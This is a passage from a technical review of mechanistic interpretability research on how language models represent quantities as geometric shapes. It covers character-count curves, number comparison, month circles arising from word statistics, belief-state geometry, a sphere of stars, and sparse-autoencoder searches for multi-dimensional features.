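The circle's score peaks at 8 characters left, whatever the width. The product keeps rising and depends heavily on the width. With a straight code, a head that could also use a constant could still compute (count, 1) · (1, −width), which is the count minus the width. That score would rise as the line filled up, but for any given width it is a straight-line function of the count, so it can't peak at a chosen distance.

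*Spatial Induction Heads* (2026) proves that a head can single out one offset using only a cosine and a sine for each axis of a grid. But with 150 positions on one circle, the right offset scores only 0.0009 higher than its neighbours. Higher-frequency waves sharpen the peak in the score, as they did in the small networks that add modulo 113, so more than two dimensions can be useful.

Turning a curve this way requires a single matrix that moves every count to the next. Most winding curves have no such matrix, but curves made of sine waves do, and Haiku's curve is close to one of these. Sine waves explain at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of principal components.

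One boundary head isn't enough either, because the first of the three responds in much the same way to 5 and to 17 characters left. The other two turn the curve by different amounts and vary most where the first does not. The sum of all three traces an evenly spaced curve that lies mostly within a plane. As before, erasing the plane had an effect mainly before line breaks, and moving the point within it changed the prediction in the aluminum example.

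Gurnee and colleagues also used the mechanism to predict a new kind of error. Some of the counting heads, which normally attend from one line break to the previous one, also attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in files that list software changes. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length, it drew those heads' attention away from the previous line break, and the model no longer predicted the next one properly. They tried 180 two-character strings in all. Most had only a moderate effect, and many of the disruptive ones also drew the heads' attention away.

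In the last step, the model compares the number of characters left with the length of the next word. Late in the network, it represents these two quantities in nearly perpendicular subspaces, along curves that bend only moderately. When the two representations are added, a flat boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't. On real text, that boundary ranks a randomly chosen position before a line break above a randomly chosen other position 91% of the time. This comparison doesn't require rotating a curve, and Qwen compares numbers in much the same way.

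### Comparing numbers along a line

Hindupur and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct prompts such as "The maximum of 99 and 61 is", after one solved example. The model gets every pair of different two-digit numbers right. Its hidden states for the numbers form a curve, as the number helix in other models would suggest, visible in the first and third principal components at layer 13.

To find out which part of the hidden state the comparison depends on, they patched parts of it from a run on one prompt, such as "99 and 61", into a run on another with the opposite outcome, such as "12 and 61". If the patched part encodes the size of the first number, the model should treat the first number as larger but still write "12", because those are the digits in the prompt. It usually did. The patch changes which position the model selects, and the model then outputs the number in that position.

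They found three directions. At the first number, distributed alignment search gave a direction *u*. A single attention head in layer 14 copies the first number's size to the token of the second number, where it lies along a direction *v*₁. The second number's own size lies along *v*₂, the first principal component there. The two sizes add up:

$$h = f_1(y_1)\,v_1 + f_2(y_2)\,v_2 + \text{everything else}$$

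"Linear" here means that each number has one direction. The spacing along *u* is closer to logarithmic, so 10 and 20 are further apart than 80 and 90. Other models have similar codes. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports that linear probes on Mistral 7B predict the logarithm of a number with an R² above 0.998 in simple prompts, but only 0.51 for numbers in scientific papers. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) adds that a logarithmic code is straight enough over short ranges that ordinary linear probes also work.

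If *f*₁ and *f*₂ have the same shape, a straight line in the plane of *v*₁ and *v*₂ separates the pairs in which the first number is larger from the rest. With natural logarithms, for example, 60 and 10 have coordinates 4.09 and 2.30, and the sign of the difference shows which number is larger.

The table shows how often each patch made the model write exactly the predicted number, over 400 held-out cases:

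| Part copied | First number changed | Second number changed |
|---|---|---|
| *u*, at the first number | 94% | – |
| Whole hidden state, at the first number | 0.3% | – |
| *v*₁, in the head's output | 46% | 0% |
| *v*₂ | 0% | 78.5% |
| Plane of *v*₁ and *v*₂ | 81% | 94% |
| Whole hidden state after layer 14, at the second number | 82.5% | 11.5% |

The last figure is low because the full patch also copies digits. With 70 as the source and 33 in the prompt, for instance, the model wrote "30". When only the first digit counts, the full patch succeeds 98.5% of the time and the plane 94.8%. So at the second number, two dimensions out of 3,584 affect the comparison almost as much as the whole hidden state does, which is the best evidence that the curve matters little there.

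The evidence for *u* is harder to interpret. The full patch at the first number sets the coordinate along *u* to the same value, yet it almost never gives the predicted answer, even when judged by the first digit alone (7%). The rest of the hidden state must either cancel the effect or change the answer in some other way. The 94% therefore measures the effect of *u* when everything else stays the same, which may differ from its effect in an ordinary run. Searches like this can also overfit. One direction found with only 16 examples scored 100% on those and 69% on new ones, so the researchers used 128. A second search from another starting point found nearly the same direction.

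The model computes the straight boundary in stages. Six neurons in the layer 14 MLP respond to limited ranges of the two numbers, or compare them within a range. Six more in layer 15 combine these local results into a signal for which number is larger. Holding all twelve neurons at their pre-patch values greatly reduced the effect of patching the plane. With three numbers, the model represents, at the second and third numbers, whether each is the largest so far. The evidence for this is weaker, because the patches often shifted the scores without changing the answer.

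Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that their patches mostly test sufficiency. They don't report removing the straight directions while leaving the curve in place, so the curve could be a backup. They also test only pairs of numbers that differ by at least 10 and have different first digits, although Qwen also gets closer pairs such as 61 and 62 right. A logarithmic line is least precise for pairs like 98 and 99, so those are the pairs to test for any use of the curve.

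*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) tested close comparisons, such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. Accuracy in Qwen3 and Olmo models fell sharply when the two lengths were similar. In one Qwen3 model, for lengths within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, the true difference explained only 2% of the variance in the model's preference, while two simple cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 76%. Patching subspaces aligned with these cues shifted the answers. Here the model also compares along separate lines, but it combines them crudely when units are involved.

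### Do heads in other models turn curves?

Open models have the counting curve too. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) wrapped web text at 150 characters. Gemma 2 9B predicted 77.9% of the line breaks, Qwen3 8B 62.5%, and the GPT-2 models at most 19.7%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average hidden states for each count form a smooth curve with 97.1% of its variance in three components, compared with Haiku's 95% in six. The curve makes nearly one turn over the length of a line, but any smooth sequence forms an arch that goes most of the way round its centre, so the shape adds little evidence. T-Tech did not look for boundary heads.

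Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked at attention heads in three open models. They averaged the hidden states for each value of a quantity, such as each level of indentation in Python code, and multiplied the averages by a head's query matrix, $W_Q$. Their twist score is 1 minus the correlation between the distances among the averages before and after this step. These are the highest scores for any head:

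| Quantity | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Indentation | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Table row | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Order of magnitude of a number | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.72 |

In Qwen, the heads that twist indentation most keep its levels roughly in order (a rank correlation of at least 0.77), while those that twist numbers scramble their order (at most 0.23). Bassi and Tomar interpret the twisting of indentation as the kind of computation found in Haiku.

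But the score measures distortion, and a pure rotation doesn't change any distances, so a head that slid a curve along itself perfectly, as in the toy example, would score 0. The score also covers only one curve, whereas a boundary head is defined by how it lines up two. The table therefore shows that heads in Qwen3 4B reshape the curves for some of these quantities much more than heads in the Gemma models do, but we can't tell from it which models have boundary heads.

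Bassi and Tomar suggest that heads have little to reshape when the token itself reveals the value, as they think it does for bracket depth. They call this tentative because it rests on four tasks. The bracket example is also doubtful, because a bracket's depth depends on all the brackets before it. In Gemma 2 2B, the averages for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical and only depth 0 is clearly different, which would make the data look one-dimensional whatever the cause. Their patching experiments show that probes depend on the identified subspaces. In Qwen, replacing three dimensions cut the probe's accuracy on indentation from 90% to 38%, while replacing random dimensions made no difference. Bassi and Tomar did not test how patching affects the models' own predictions.

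### What differs between the two tasks

Haiku's boundary heads use a dot product to detect a particular distance, such as 8 characters left, between quantities at two different tokens. Qwen only has to determine which of two numbers is larger, and it first brings both to the same token. When quantities are encoded along a straight line, a dot product between them can't peak at a chosen distance, but their difference is enough to tell which is larger. This part of the explanation follows from mathematics. The interventions add good evidence that Haiku uses its count subspace and that Qwen can compare numbers with two directions.

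These demands may have led the models to their different methods, but this is conjecture, because the studies differ in model, type of quantity and range of values as well as in kind of comparison. The most helpful evidence comes from Haiku, which rotates curves to find how many characters are left, then compares that number with the next word's length in a nearly flat arrangement. A difference between models can't explain why one network uses both methods. However, Gurnee and colleagues tested the flat arrangement only by how well it separates line breaks from other tokens, and did not intervene on the word's length.

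Resolution could also matter, though this is untested too. A line break depends on a few characters out of as many as 150, whereas Hindupur and colleagues patched only pairs that were far apart. Arithmetic seems to be an intermediate case. When Kumar and colleagues intervened only on the directions that a fitted shape occupies, they kept about 61% of the effect of intervening on the full probe subspace.

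We could separate two of these explanations by asking Qwen whether two numbers are exactly 8 apart. If *u*, *v*₁ and *v*₂ still controlled the answer, recognising a distance would not in itself require a curve. Some of Qwen's layer 14 neurons respond when two numbers are close together, so an MLP may be able to recognise a distance from straight codes. In that case, the curve would be needed because the comparison happens inside an attention head.

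## Shapes predicted from the data: calendar words, beliefs and the night sky

Researchers found most of the shapes described so far by plotting hidden states and explaining the plot afterwards. They can also start from the data, work out which shape the training text should produce, and then look for it in the model. Such a prediction can fail, so a match is better evidence than a pattern someone happened to notice. This approach can also show that a shape has a simple cause unrelated to any calculation, as it did for the months.

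### Why word counts put the months on a circle

In ordinary text, "January" occurs near "February" more often than near "August". Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, show that this pattern is enough to produce a circle. For each pair of words, they compare how often the two occur close together, $P_{ij}$, with how often they would by chance, $P_iP_j$:

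$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}$$

Older methods such as word2vec give each word one fixed vector. In effect, they choose vectors whose dot products match *M* as closely as the number of dimensions allows. The principal components of these vectors therefore come from the eigenvectors of *M*, the patterns that multiplication by *M* only stretches or shrinks.

Now assume that the entry for two months depends only on the gap between them, counted around the year. Call it $c_d$ for a gap of *d* months. Each row of the 12 × 12 table is then the row above it shifted by one place, which makes the matrix circulant. Multiplying it by the wave $v_j = \cos(2\pi j/12)$ gives

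$$(Mv)_i = \sum_d c_d \cos\tfrac{2\pi(i+d)}{12} = \cos\tfrac{2\pi i}{12}\sum_d c_d\cos\tfrac{2\pi d}{12} \;-\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi i}{12}\sum_d c_d\sin\tfrac{2\pi d}{12}$$

The last sum is zero, because a month *d* places ahead and one *d* places behind have the same $c_d$ and opposite sines. This leaves the original wave times a number, so the cosine is an eigenvector, and so is the sine, with the same eigenvalue. Waves with two or more cycles per year are also eigenvectors, but if co-occurrence falls gradually as months get further apart, the one-cycle pair has the largest eigenvalue once the overall mean is removed. Plotting the months with that pair as coordinates gives a circle.

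Four seasons keep the arithmetic short. Suppose the entry is 3 for a season with itself, 1 for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones:

| Season | Row of *M* | Cosine wave | *M* times the wave | Position on the first two components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 3, 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 3 | (1.22, 0) |
| Summer | 1, 3, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 1.22) |
| Autumn | 0, 1, 3, 1 | −1 | −3 | (−1.22, 0) |
| Winter | 1, 0, 1, 3 | 0 | 0 | (0, −1.22) |

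The cosine wave and the sine wave (0, 1, 0, −1) both come back three times as large. The alternating wave (1, −1, 1, −1) comes back unchanged, so it gives a third, weaker component that separates spring and autumn from summer and winter.

Karkada and colleagues counted co-occurrences in 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia. The table for the months was close to circulant, and its entries fell off roughly exponentially with the gap between months. The word vectors formed the predicted circle, and so did the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B for prompts like "The month of the year is January". "May" was out of place among the word vectors because it is also a verb, so the researchers left it out when computing the principal components. In Gemma, the full prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, and its distortion fades from layer to layer, so the hidden states reflect more than word counts.

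Years don't repeat in a cycle, so the same theory predicts that they form an open curve made of slow waves, much like GPT-2's spiral of positions. The Wikipedia vectors follow this curve, with kinks at the two world wars, which have unusually many articles about them.

The theory also predicts how strong the faster waves should be. With an exponential fall-off, the circle that goes round twice a year should have at least about a quarter of the variance of the first one, which bends the ring of months into a saddle in three dimensions. The functions that Liao fitted to Llama 3 8B's month sums are consistent with this, as the 2γ circle had 31% of the variance of the γ circle. But an exponential that gives this ratio would give the odd-or-even function only about one percentage point of the total variance, and Liao measured 7.4 points. Word statistics could therefore be another explanation for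 the second circle, but probably not for the odd-or-even function, which a base-10 sum would produce.

### Deleting every sentence about two months

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle comes only from months occurring near each other. They set every month–month entry of *M* to zero, as if months occurred together only by chance. Word vectors with 1,000 dimensions, far fewer than the 25,000 words in the vocabulary, still put the months in order around a circle.

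The rest of the vocabulary restores the order of the months. "Ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Thousands of such words depend on the time of year, which gives *M* a few very large eigenvalues that 144 changed entries barely affect. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. Anyone testing the theory on a language model therefore probably couldn't remove the circle by filtering out training sentences that mention two months.

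*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* reaches a similar explanation using a network that compresses and reconstructs lists of the words in a passage. When "December" and "Christmas" overlap in the compressed vector, each helps to reconstruct the other, so the network can use overlap that it would normally have to filter out in superposition. With 1,000 dimensions for 10,000 words, the months formed a circle. With enough dimensions, the network gave every month its own perpendicular direction and the circle disappeared. Roman numerals were still in order at a size where the months no longer were.

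### What a circle alone can show

The word vectors and the compression network both place the months in a circle, though neither ever adds anything to a month, so a circle alone can't show that a model calculates by rotating. It is therefore not surprising that GPT-2 has a weekday circle even though it fails almost all the weekday sums.

A circle that comes from word counts can still affect the model's computation, because later layers can use any structure that is available. The interventions of Engels and colleagues show that these layers do respond to the circle.

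*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* describes circles that word counts can't explain. In modular addition, each pair of numbers occurs only once, so the data contains no correlations that could produce a circle, yet networks still learn circles because their computation requires sines and cosines. The paper calls these value-coding features, as opposed to presence-coding features, which only detect that something like "December" is present. Its second example is a small network that learned the compass direction (north-west, south-east and so on) of one US city from another. Linear probes recovered the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. The network was 93% accurate with only the coordinate directions kept, and 22% accurate with them removed.

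The frequencies can help tell the two kinds apart. Co-occurrence that fades gradually makes the slowest wave the strongest, whereas the network of Nanda and colleagues used five much faster waves instead. Word counts alone would therefore be enough to produce a single slow circle in a language model. But the circle could also form because it helps the model calculate, and its frequency can't rule that out.

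### When distance along a curve means something

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, prove that distance along a curve of representations is proportional to difference in the concept if two conditions hold. The first is that each value of the concept has its own point, which varies continuously with the value. The second is that, for nearby values, the cosine similarity between their points is a smooth, decreasing function of *d*², where *d* is the difference between the values.

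For vectors of length 1, the squared straight-line distance is 2 minus twice the cosine similarity. If the similarity is about 1 − *ad*² for a small distance *d* in the concept, the straight-line distance is about √(2*a*) times *d*. Adding up many small steps then gives a length along the curve proportional to the length in the concept. On the weekday circle, *a* is about 0.40, so each day adds 0.90 along the curve. Monday and Thursday are 2.69 apart along the curve but only 1.95 apart in a straight line, which is why the result concerns distance along the curve.

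In OpenAI text embeddings of the 365 dates, distances along the curve matched distances in the calendar with a correlation of 0.97. Colour names formed a loop in the order of the colour wheel, though the evidence for equal spacing was weaker. In GPT-2, the years 1900 to 1999 were almost perfectly in order, but recent years were further apart. The scale log(2019 − year) fitted this spacing much better than a linear one, with a correlation of 0.99. On the logarithmic scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. Modell and colleagues chose 2019 because GPT-2 came out that year, but they tried the logarithm only after the linear scale had failed, so the logarithmic fit needs testing on another model.

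The exponential fall-off that Karkada and colleagues measured doesn't satisfy the second condition. It has a sharp peak at zero, where similarity drops in proportion to *d* rather than *d*², so distance grows with the square root of the gap. The embeddings of dates four days apart would be only twice as far apart as those of consecutive dates. Keeping only the slowest waves rounds off the peak and restores the condition. This may partly explain why Modell and colleagues had to project the text embeddings onto a few principal components before the distances matched. They also found clear structure in the components they dropped, so calendar distance is only part of what separates two dates.

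### The beliefs of an ideal observer

For calendar words, the prediction came from counting pairs of words. When researchers know the exact process that generates a text, they can predict much stranger shapes. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) does this with hidden Markov models, which move at random between a few unseen states and produce a token at each step. An observer who knows the rules but can't see the state can calculate how likely each state is, and this list of probabilities is called a belief state.

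One of their sources repeats a cycle of three steps. In state Z it produces 0, in state O it produces 1, and in state R it produces 0 or 1 with equal probability, before returning to Z. To update a belief, multiply the probability of each state by the chance that it would produce the observed token, move each result to the next state, and rescale so that the total is 1:

| Tokens seen | Z | O | R | Chance that the next token is 1 |
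|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

After a 1, for example, state O contributes 1/3 and state R contributes half of 1/3, and these rescale to probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. Three of the four beliefs give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for the token after that. A model trained only to predict the next token therefore benefits from representing them separately.

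A source called Mess3 has three internal states. A belief about which state it is in consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The possible beliefs form a fractal inside this triangle. Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on Mess3's output and then fitted a linear regression from the 64-dimensional final hidden states to the three probabilities. The fitted points reproduced the fractal, which is very unlikely to happen by accident with such a detailed shape.

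A regression with 64 input variables might be able to produce many shapes, but fitting it on 20% of the examples and testing it on the rest gave a similar error. Shuffling the beliefs among the examples, while keeping the same fractal as the target, made the fitted points collapse to the centre of the triangle. The shape also emerged only gradually during training.

These controls don't rule out a simpler explanation for the fractal. In Mess3, the belief is a linear function of the next-token probabilities, which the final hidden state has to encode. A regression could therefore recover the fractal even if the network represented nothing beyond its next prediction.

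A second source avoids this. It produces two random bits, then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ, and repeats. An observer can hold 36 different beliefs about the source's state, many of which give the same next-token prediction. Shai and colleagues could not find the arrangement of these beliefs in any single layer, but found it when they joined the hidden states of all layers into one vector. Distances between the fitted points matched distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, and distances between next-token predictions with an R² of only 0.31. This is better evidence than the fractal that the hidden states represent beliefs, although joining the layers also gives the regression several times as many inputs.

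A transformer can predict the same source perfectly even when the beliefs can't be read off linearly, as in a hand-built example that Shai and colleagues cite. They did not test whether their trained networks use the belief states or update them by the rule above.

### Beliefs in pretrained models

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for the same structure in six open language models that had never been trained on such sources. Each prompt was a sequence of 20,000 letters from one of 40 hidden Markov models, and the language model had to infer the rules as it went along. Predictions improved for 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off.

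After that point, linear probes recovered the beliefs with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99, while shuffled beliefs gave very low values. Thirty of the sources were new designs in which beliefs contain more information than the next-token prediction. On these, the probes did better than next-token probabilities alone would allow. On Mess3 they had no such advantage, as expected.

Balcells and colleagues also replaced the part of the hidden state that lies in the probe's subspace. Predictions stayed about as good when they inserted the part for the correct belief, but became much worse when they inserted the part for an unrelated one. So the models use this subspace, but it may hold more than beliefs about the source. Probes could also recover the beliefs that would fit a related source with different settings, and did so more accurately than the true beliefs alone would allow. Part of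 the high R² may therefore come from something more general, such as a record of recent letters.

In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 1B lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one roughly matched the distribution. Hidden states for means from 300 to 700 lay along one curve, and those for different spreads lay along another. When the mean jumped from 300 to 700 partway through a list, the model's predictions soon centred on the new mean but became too spread out and took about 300 tokens to narrow again.

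They then steered the hidden state from a mean of 300 towards 700. Halfway along a straight line, the output had roughly the right mean but was much too wide. Following the curve kept the spread closer to the intended 100. Wurgaft and colleagues saw something similar with weekdays, but here the points in between have a clear meaning. A list with a mean of 350 is an ordinary prompt, and its hidden states lie between those for 300 and 400, so the curve passes through states that the model produces. Averaging the probes for neighbouring means also gave a good approximation of the probe for the mean in between.

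The curve may describe only the model's prediction of the next number rather than a belief, because Sarfati and colleagues read the hidden states at the comma, just before the model predicts a number. In this task, an estimate of the mean is nearly the same as a prediction centred on it, so the task is more like Mess3 than like the source with 36 beliefs.

### A sphere of stars

In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) tested a prediction with one more dimension. Stars seen from Earth appear to lie on a sphere, so the hidden states for their names might also lie on a sphere. They put the names of 188 objects (85 bright stars, the 88 constellations and 15 galaxies, nebulae and clusters) into 25 prompts such as "the closest constellation to X is", and gave these to seven open models of 32 to 235 billion parameters.

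At each layer they reduced the hidden states at the last token to eight principal components and fitted a regression to the three coordinates of each object on a unit sphere. They tested it by predicting each object's position from a fit to all the others. In six of the models, R² reached 65 to 85%, and the typical error at the best layers was 12 to 21 degrees, compared with 90 degrees for random guesses. Many constellations are 20 to 30 degrees across.

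Star catalogues give positions as two numbers like longitude and latitude, so a flat map was an obvious alternative to a sphere. A flat map puts objects at 1 and 359 degrees of longitude at opposite edges, although they are neighbours in the sky. Berdnikov and Liokumovich modelled the squared distances between hidden states as a weighted sum of the squared distances along each coordinate of the sphere and the flat map. The flat map's longitude got a weight of zero or less. They found no consistent sign that the representation encodes how far away the stars are.

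They call the sphere the first known curved, irreducible feature with more than one dimension (a circle counts as one-dimensional, because one number gives the position on it). If the shape really is a sphere, it is irreducible because its three coordinates can't vary independently. Their squares must add up to 1, so when one coordinate is 1, as at the pole, the other two must be 0. The claim to be first is less certain, because researchers had already reported a sphere for cities on Earth.

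Word statistics could explain this shape as well. If the co-occurrence of two objects depended only on the angle between them and decreased gradually as that angle grew, and the objects were evenly spread over the sky, the leading eigenvectors would be the three coordinates of a sphere, as they are a cosine and a sine for the months. Berdnikov and Liokumovich leave open whether this is the cause. Counting how often the 188 names occur together would be an easy way to test it.

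Another possible explanation is that the sphere at the last token arranges the objects by the words the model is about to produce. Two stars that are close in the sky have many of the same neighbours, so a prompt such as "the closest constellation to X is" has similar answers for both. This explanation would fit the results for prompts about other subjects, such as an object's age or temperature, where the sphere vanished from the first eight components and was weak even in the first 32.

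Nobody has intervened on the sphere, and models may not need it to know where stars are. The sphere was barely detectable in gpt-oss-120b, unlike in the other six models. Yet when asked for coordinates and allowed to reason, gpt-oss-120b placed over 70% of the objects within one degree, about as well as the other reasoning models and far more precisely than any of the spheres did.

### Comparing rival shapes on the same data

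Berdnikov and Liokumovich had to devise their own test to separate a sphere from a flat map. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, offer a general one, which they also used to find the subspaces in the noise experiment described earlier. A researcher states each candidate shape as a rule for the distance between two labels. For dates, with 1 January at 0 and 31 December at 1, some of the rules are:

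| Shape | Distance for labels δ apart | 1 January to 31 December | 1 January to 2 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | δ | 1 | 0.5 |
| Semicircle | 2 sin(πδ/2) | 2 | 1.41 |
| Circle | 2 sin(π · min(δ, 1 − δ)) | 0 | 2 |

The method then looks for a matrix *W* that projects the hidden states into a few dimensions so that their distances match the rule:

$$\min_W \sum_{i<j}\left(\|W(x_i - x_j)\|^2 - d(y_i, y_j)^2\right)^2$$

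Every shape is scored by its stress on held-out data, which is the sum of squared errors in the distances divided by the sum of squared target distances. Lower stress is better, and all shapes use the same hidden states.

In short stories about three people, the best shape for dates was a circle in most of the models. Lengths of time fitted a logarithmic line, though the durations in the prompts were spaced logarithmically. After the same sentences about birthdays, the best shape at the last token was a circle when the prompt asked who was oldest, but separate clusters when it asked who was born in summer.

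For cities around the world, a sphere had the lowest stress in all three models tested:

| Model | Flat map | Cylinder | Distance along the Earth's surface | Sphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

Such narrow margins are common. For the temporal tasks, Tiblias and colleagues needed 500 resampled datasets to establish a clear winner, and they suggest that models may hold several valid shapes at once. The waves in calendar words could explain the narrow margins more simply, because a linear map can turn a circle and its faster overtones into an approximate line. In Karkada and colleagues' theory, the first circle can account for 61% of the variance in a date's position on a line from January to December, and the first two circles for 76%. One representation can therefore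 score fairly well under both the circular and linear rules.

The method can't distinguish shapes when there are few labels. If a model gave each of the seven days its own perpendicular direction, one choice of *W* would map them to a perfect circle and another to a perfect line, and both would also work on new sentences about the same days. Randomly shuffling the labels, as Tiblias and colleagues did as a control, doesn't reveal this problem because it only tests whether the hidden states contain the label. Leaving out whole labels, as Berdnikov and Liokumovich did with each star, does reveal it, because a projection that had only memorised positions couldn't correctly place an object left out of the fitting.

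## Finding the components without naming them first: sparse autoencoders

Regression, probes and supervised scaling all start from labels, so they can only find components for variables that someone has already thought of. A sparse autoencoder needs only the hidden states, so researchers can train one on a billion tokens of ordinary text and interpret its parts afterwards. Engels and colleagues used this approach to search GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for multi-dimensional features of any kind.

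### How an autoencoder splits a hidden state

An encoder turns the hidden state *h* into a long list of activations, and a decoder turns the list back into a vector:

$$a = \text{ReLU}(Eh), \qquad \hat{h} = a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + \dots + a_m d_m$$

Here *E* is a learned matrix, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and the vectors $d_j$ are the dictionary directions. Training adjusts *E* and the directions to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over many hidden states:

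$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \times (\text{number of activations above zero})$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second rewards using few directions. Gradient descent can't optimize the number of directions directly because that number changes in jumps, so in practice researchers replace it with a smoother quantity, such as the sum of the activations. The Mistral autoencoder has 65,536 directions for hidden states of 4,096 dimensions.

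A standard sparse autoencoder outputs a sum of components, each a single direction with a strength of zero or more. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue that every autoencoder design assumes something about how models encode concepts, and that this assumption affects which concepts it can detect. The standard design assumes that each concept is a single direction, which doesn't fit a concept encoded as a circle.

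### Why a circle takes many directions

Engels and colleagues trained small autoencoders on points spread evenly around a circle. With two directions, both had to be active on every point. Non-negative amounts of two directions can't reach every point around the centre, so the autoencoder also learned an offset that moved its starting point. With ten directions, the offset was close to zero, the directions spread out around the circle, and only some were active on each point. Turning all ten directions by a few degrees would have worked equally well, so the individual directions had no special meaning.

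The penalty explains why the extra directions help. Suppose the penalty is the sum of the activations and all directions have length 1. Rebuilding a point halfway between two directions 90 degrees apart takes 0.71 of each, or 1.41 in total. If the directions are 36 degrees apart, it takes 0.53 of each, or 1.05 in total. A point that lies exactly on a direction costs 1, the minimum. These are the averages over the whole circle when the reconstruction is perfect:

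| Evenly spaced directions | Angle between neighbours | Average sum of activations |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 1.27 |
| 10 | 36° | 1.03 |
| 24 | 15° | 1.01 |

Adding directions always reduces the penalty, but each one reduces it by less than the last. A weekday circle will therefore tend to appear in the dictionary as several similar directions, much as Haiku's character count did. Researchers call this feature splitting. Nothing in the dictionary marks these directions as a group.

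### What counts as irreducible

Any two features can be put side by side and called a two-dimensional feature, so a search needs a definition that rules this out. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts, *a* and *b*, that meet at least one of these conditions:

$$p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b) \qquad \text{or} \qquad p(a,b) = w\,p(a)\,\delta(b) + (1-w)\,p(a,b)$$

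Under the first condition, the two parts are statistically independent, and the feature is separable. For example, latitude and longitude are separable if knowing one reveals nothing about the other. Under the second condition, *b* is exactly zero for a fraction *w* of the points, and the feature is a mixture. (The two terms on the right describe separate sets of points, so the *p* in the last term differs from the *p* on the left.) The breed of a dog is a mixture if each breed has its own direction, because the coordinate for "poodle" is zero whenever the dog is a beagle.

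Taken literally, the second condition would also catch seven exact points on a circle, since a line through two of them holds two sevenths of the distribution. Real hidden states don't meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no test with two scores:

$$S(f) = \min_{\text{rotations}} I(a;b), \qquad M_\varepsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\left(|v\cdot f + c| < \varepsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v\cdot f + c)^2]}\right)$$

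The separability index *S* is the mutual information between the two parts, meaning how many bits one reveals about the other, at the rotation that makes this smallest. The mixture index *M* is the largest share of the points that fits inside one thin strip, with ε = 0.1 setting the strip's width. An irreducible feature has a high *S* and a low *M*. Three idealised features would score as follows:

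| Feature | *M* | *S* (bits) | (1 − *M*) × *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latitude and longitude, spread evenly over a square | 11% | 0 | 0 |
| Three dog breeds at the corners of a triangle | 67% | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| Seven weekdays on a circle | 29% | 1.95 | 1.39 |

On the circle, the two coordinates depend on each other however the axes are rotated. For example, if the cosine is 0.62, the day is Tuesday or Sunday, so the sine can only be 0.78 or −0.78.

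Both scores measure how the points are distributed, not how the model uses them. Engels and colleagues also considered a definition based on interventions, which depends on whether a subspace can be split into parts without changing the model's answers. They decided against it because it requires a fixed set of prompts, which their search was meant to avoid.

With this definition they restated the superposition hypothesis:

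$$h = V_1 f_1 + V_2 f_2 + V_3 f_3 + \dots$$

Each $f_i$ is now an irreducible feature with a few dimensions, and the columns of $V_i$ span its subspace. The rest is the same as in ordinary superposition, except that subspaces, rather than single directions, are nearly perpendicular. They proved that the number of subspaces that fit can still grow exponentially with the size of the hidden state, although the number their proof guarantees falls quickly as the features gain dimensions.

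### Searching GPT-2 and Mistral

If the hypothesis is right, directions that belong to one feature should be similar to each other and nearly perpendicular to the rest. The search relies on this:

1. Group the dictionary directions by cosine similarity.
2. For each cluster, run text through the model and keep the hidden states that activate at least one direction in the cluster. Rebuild them from those directions alone.
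3. Run PCA on the rebuilt vectors, then inspect the plots or compute *S* and *M*.

In a test on artificial data, the method separated two circles in perpendicular planes. This was an easy case because each point lay on only one circle, whereas a real hidden state contains many features at once.

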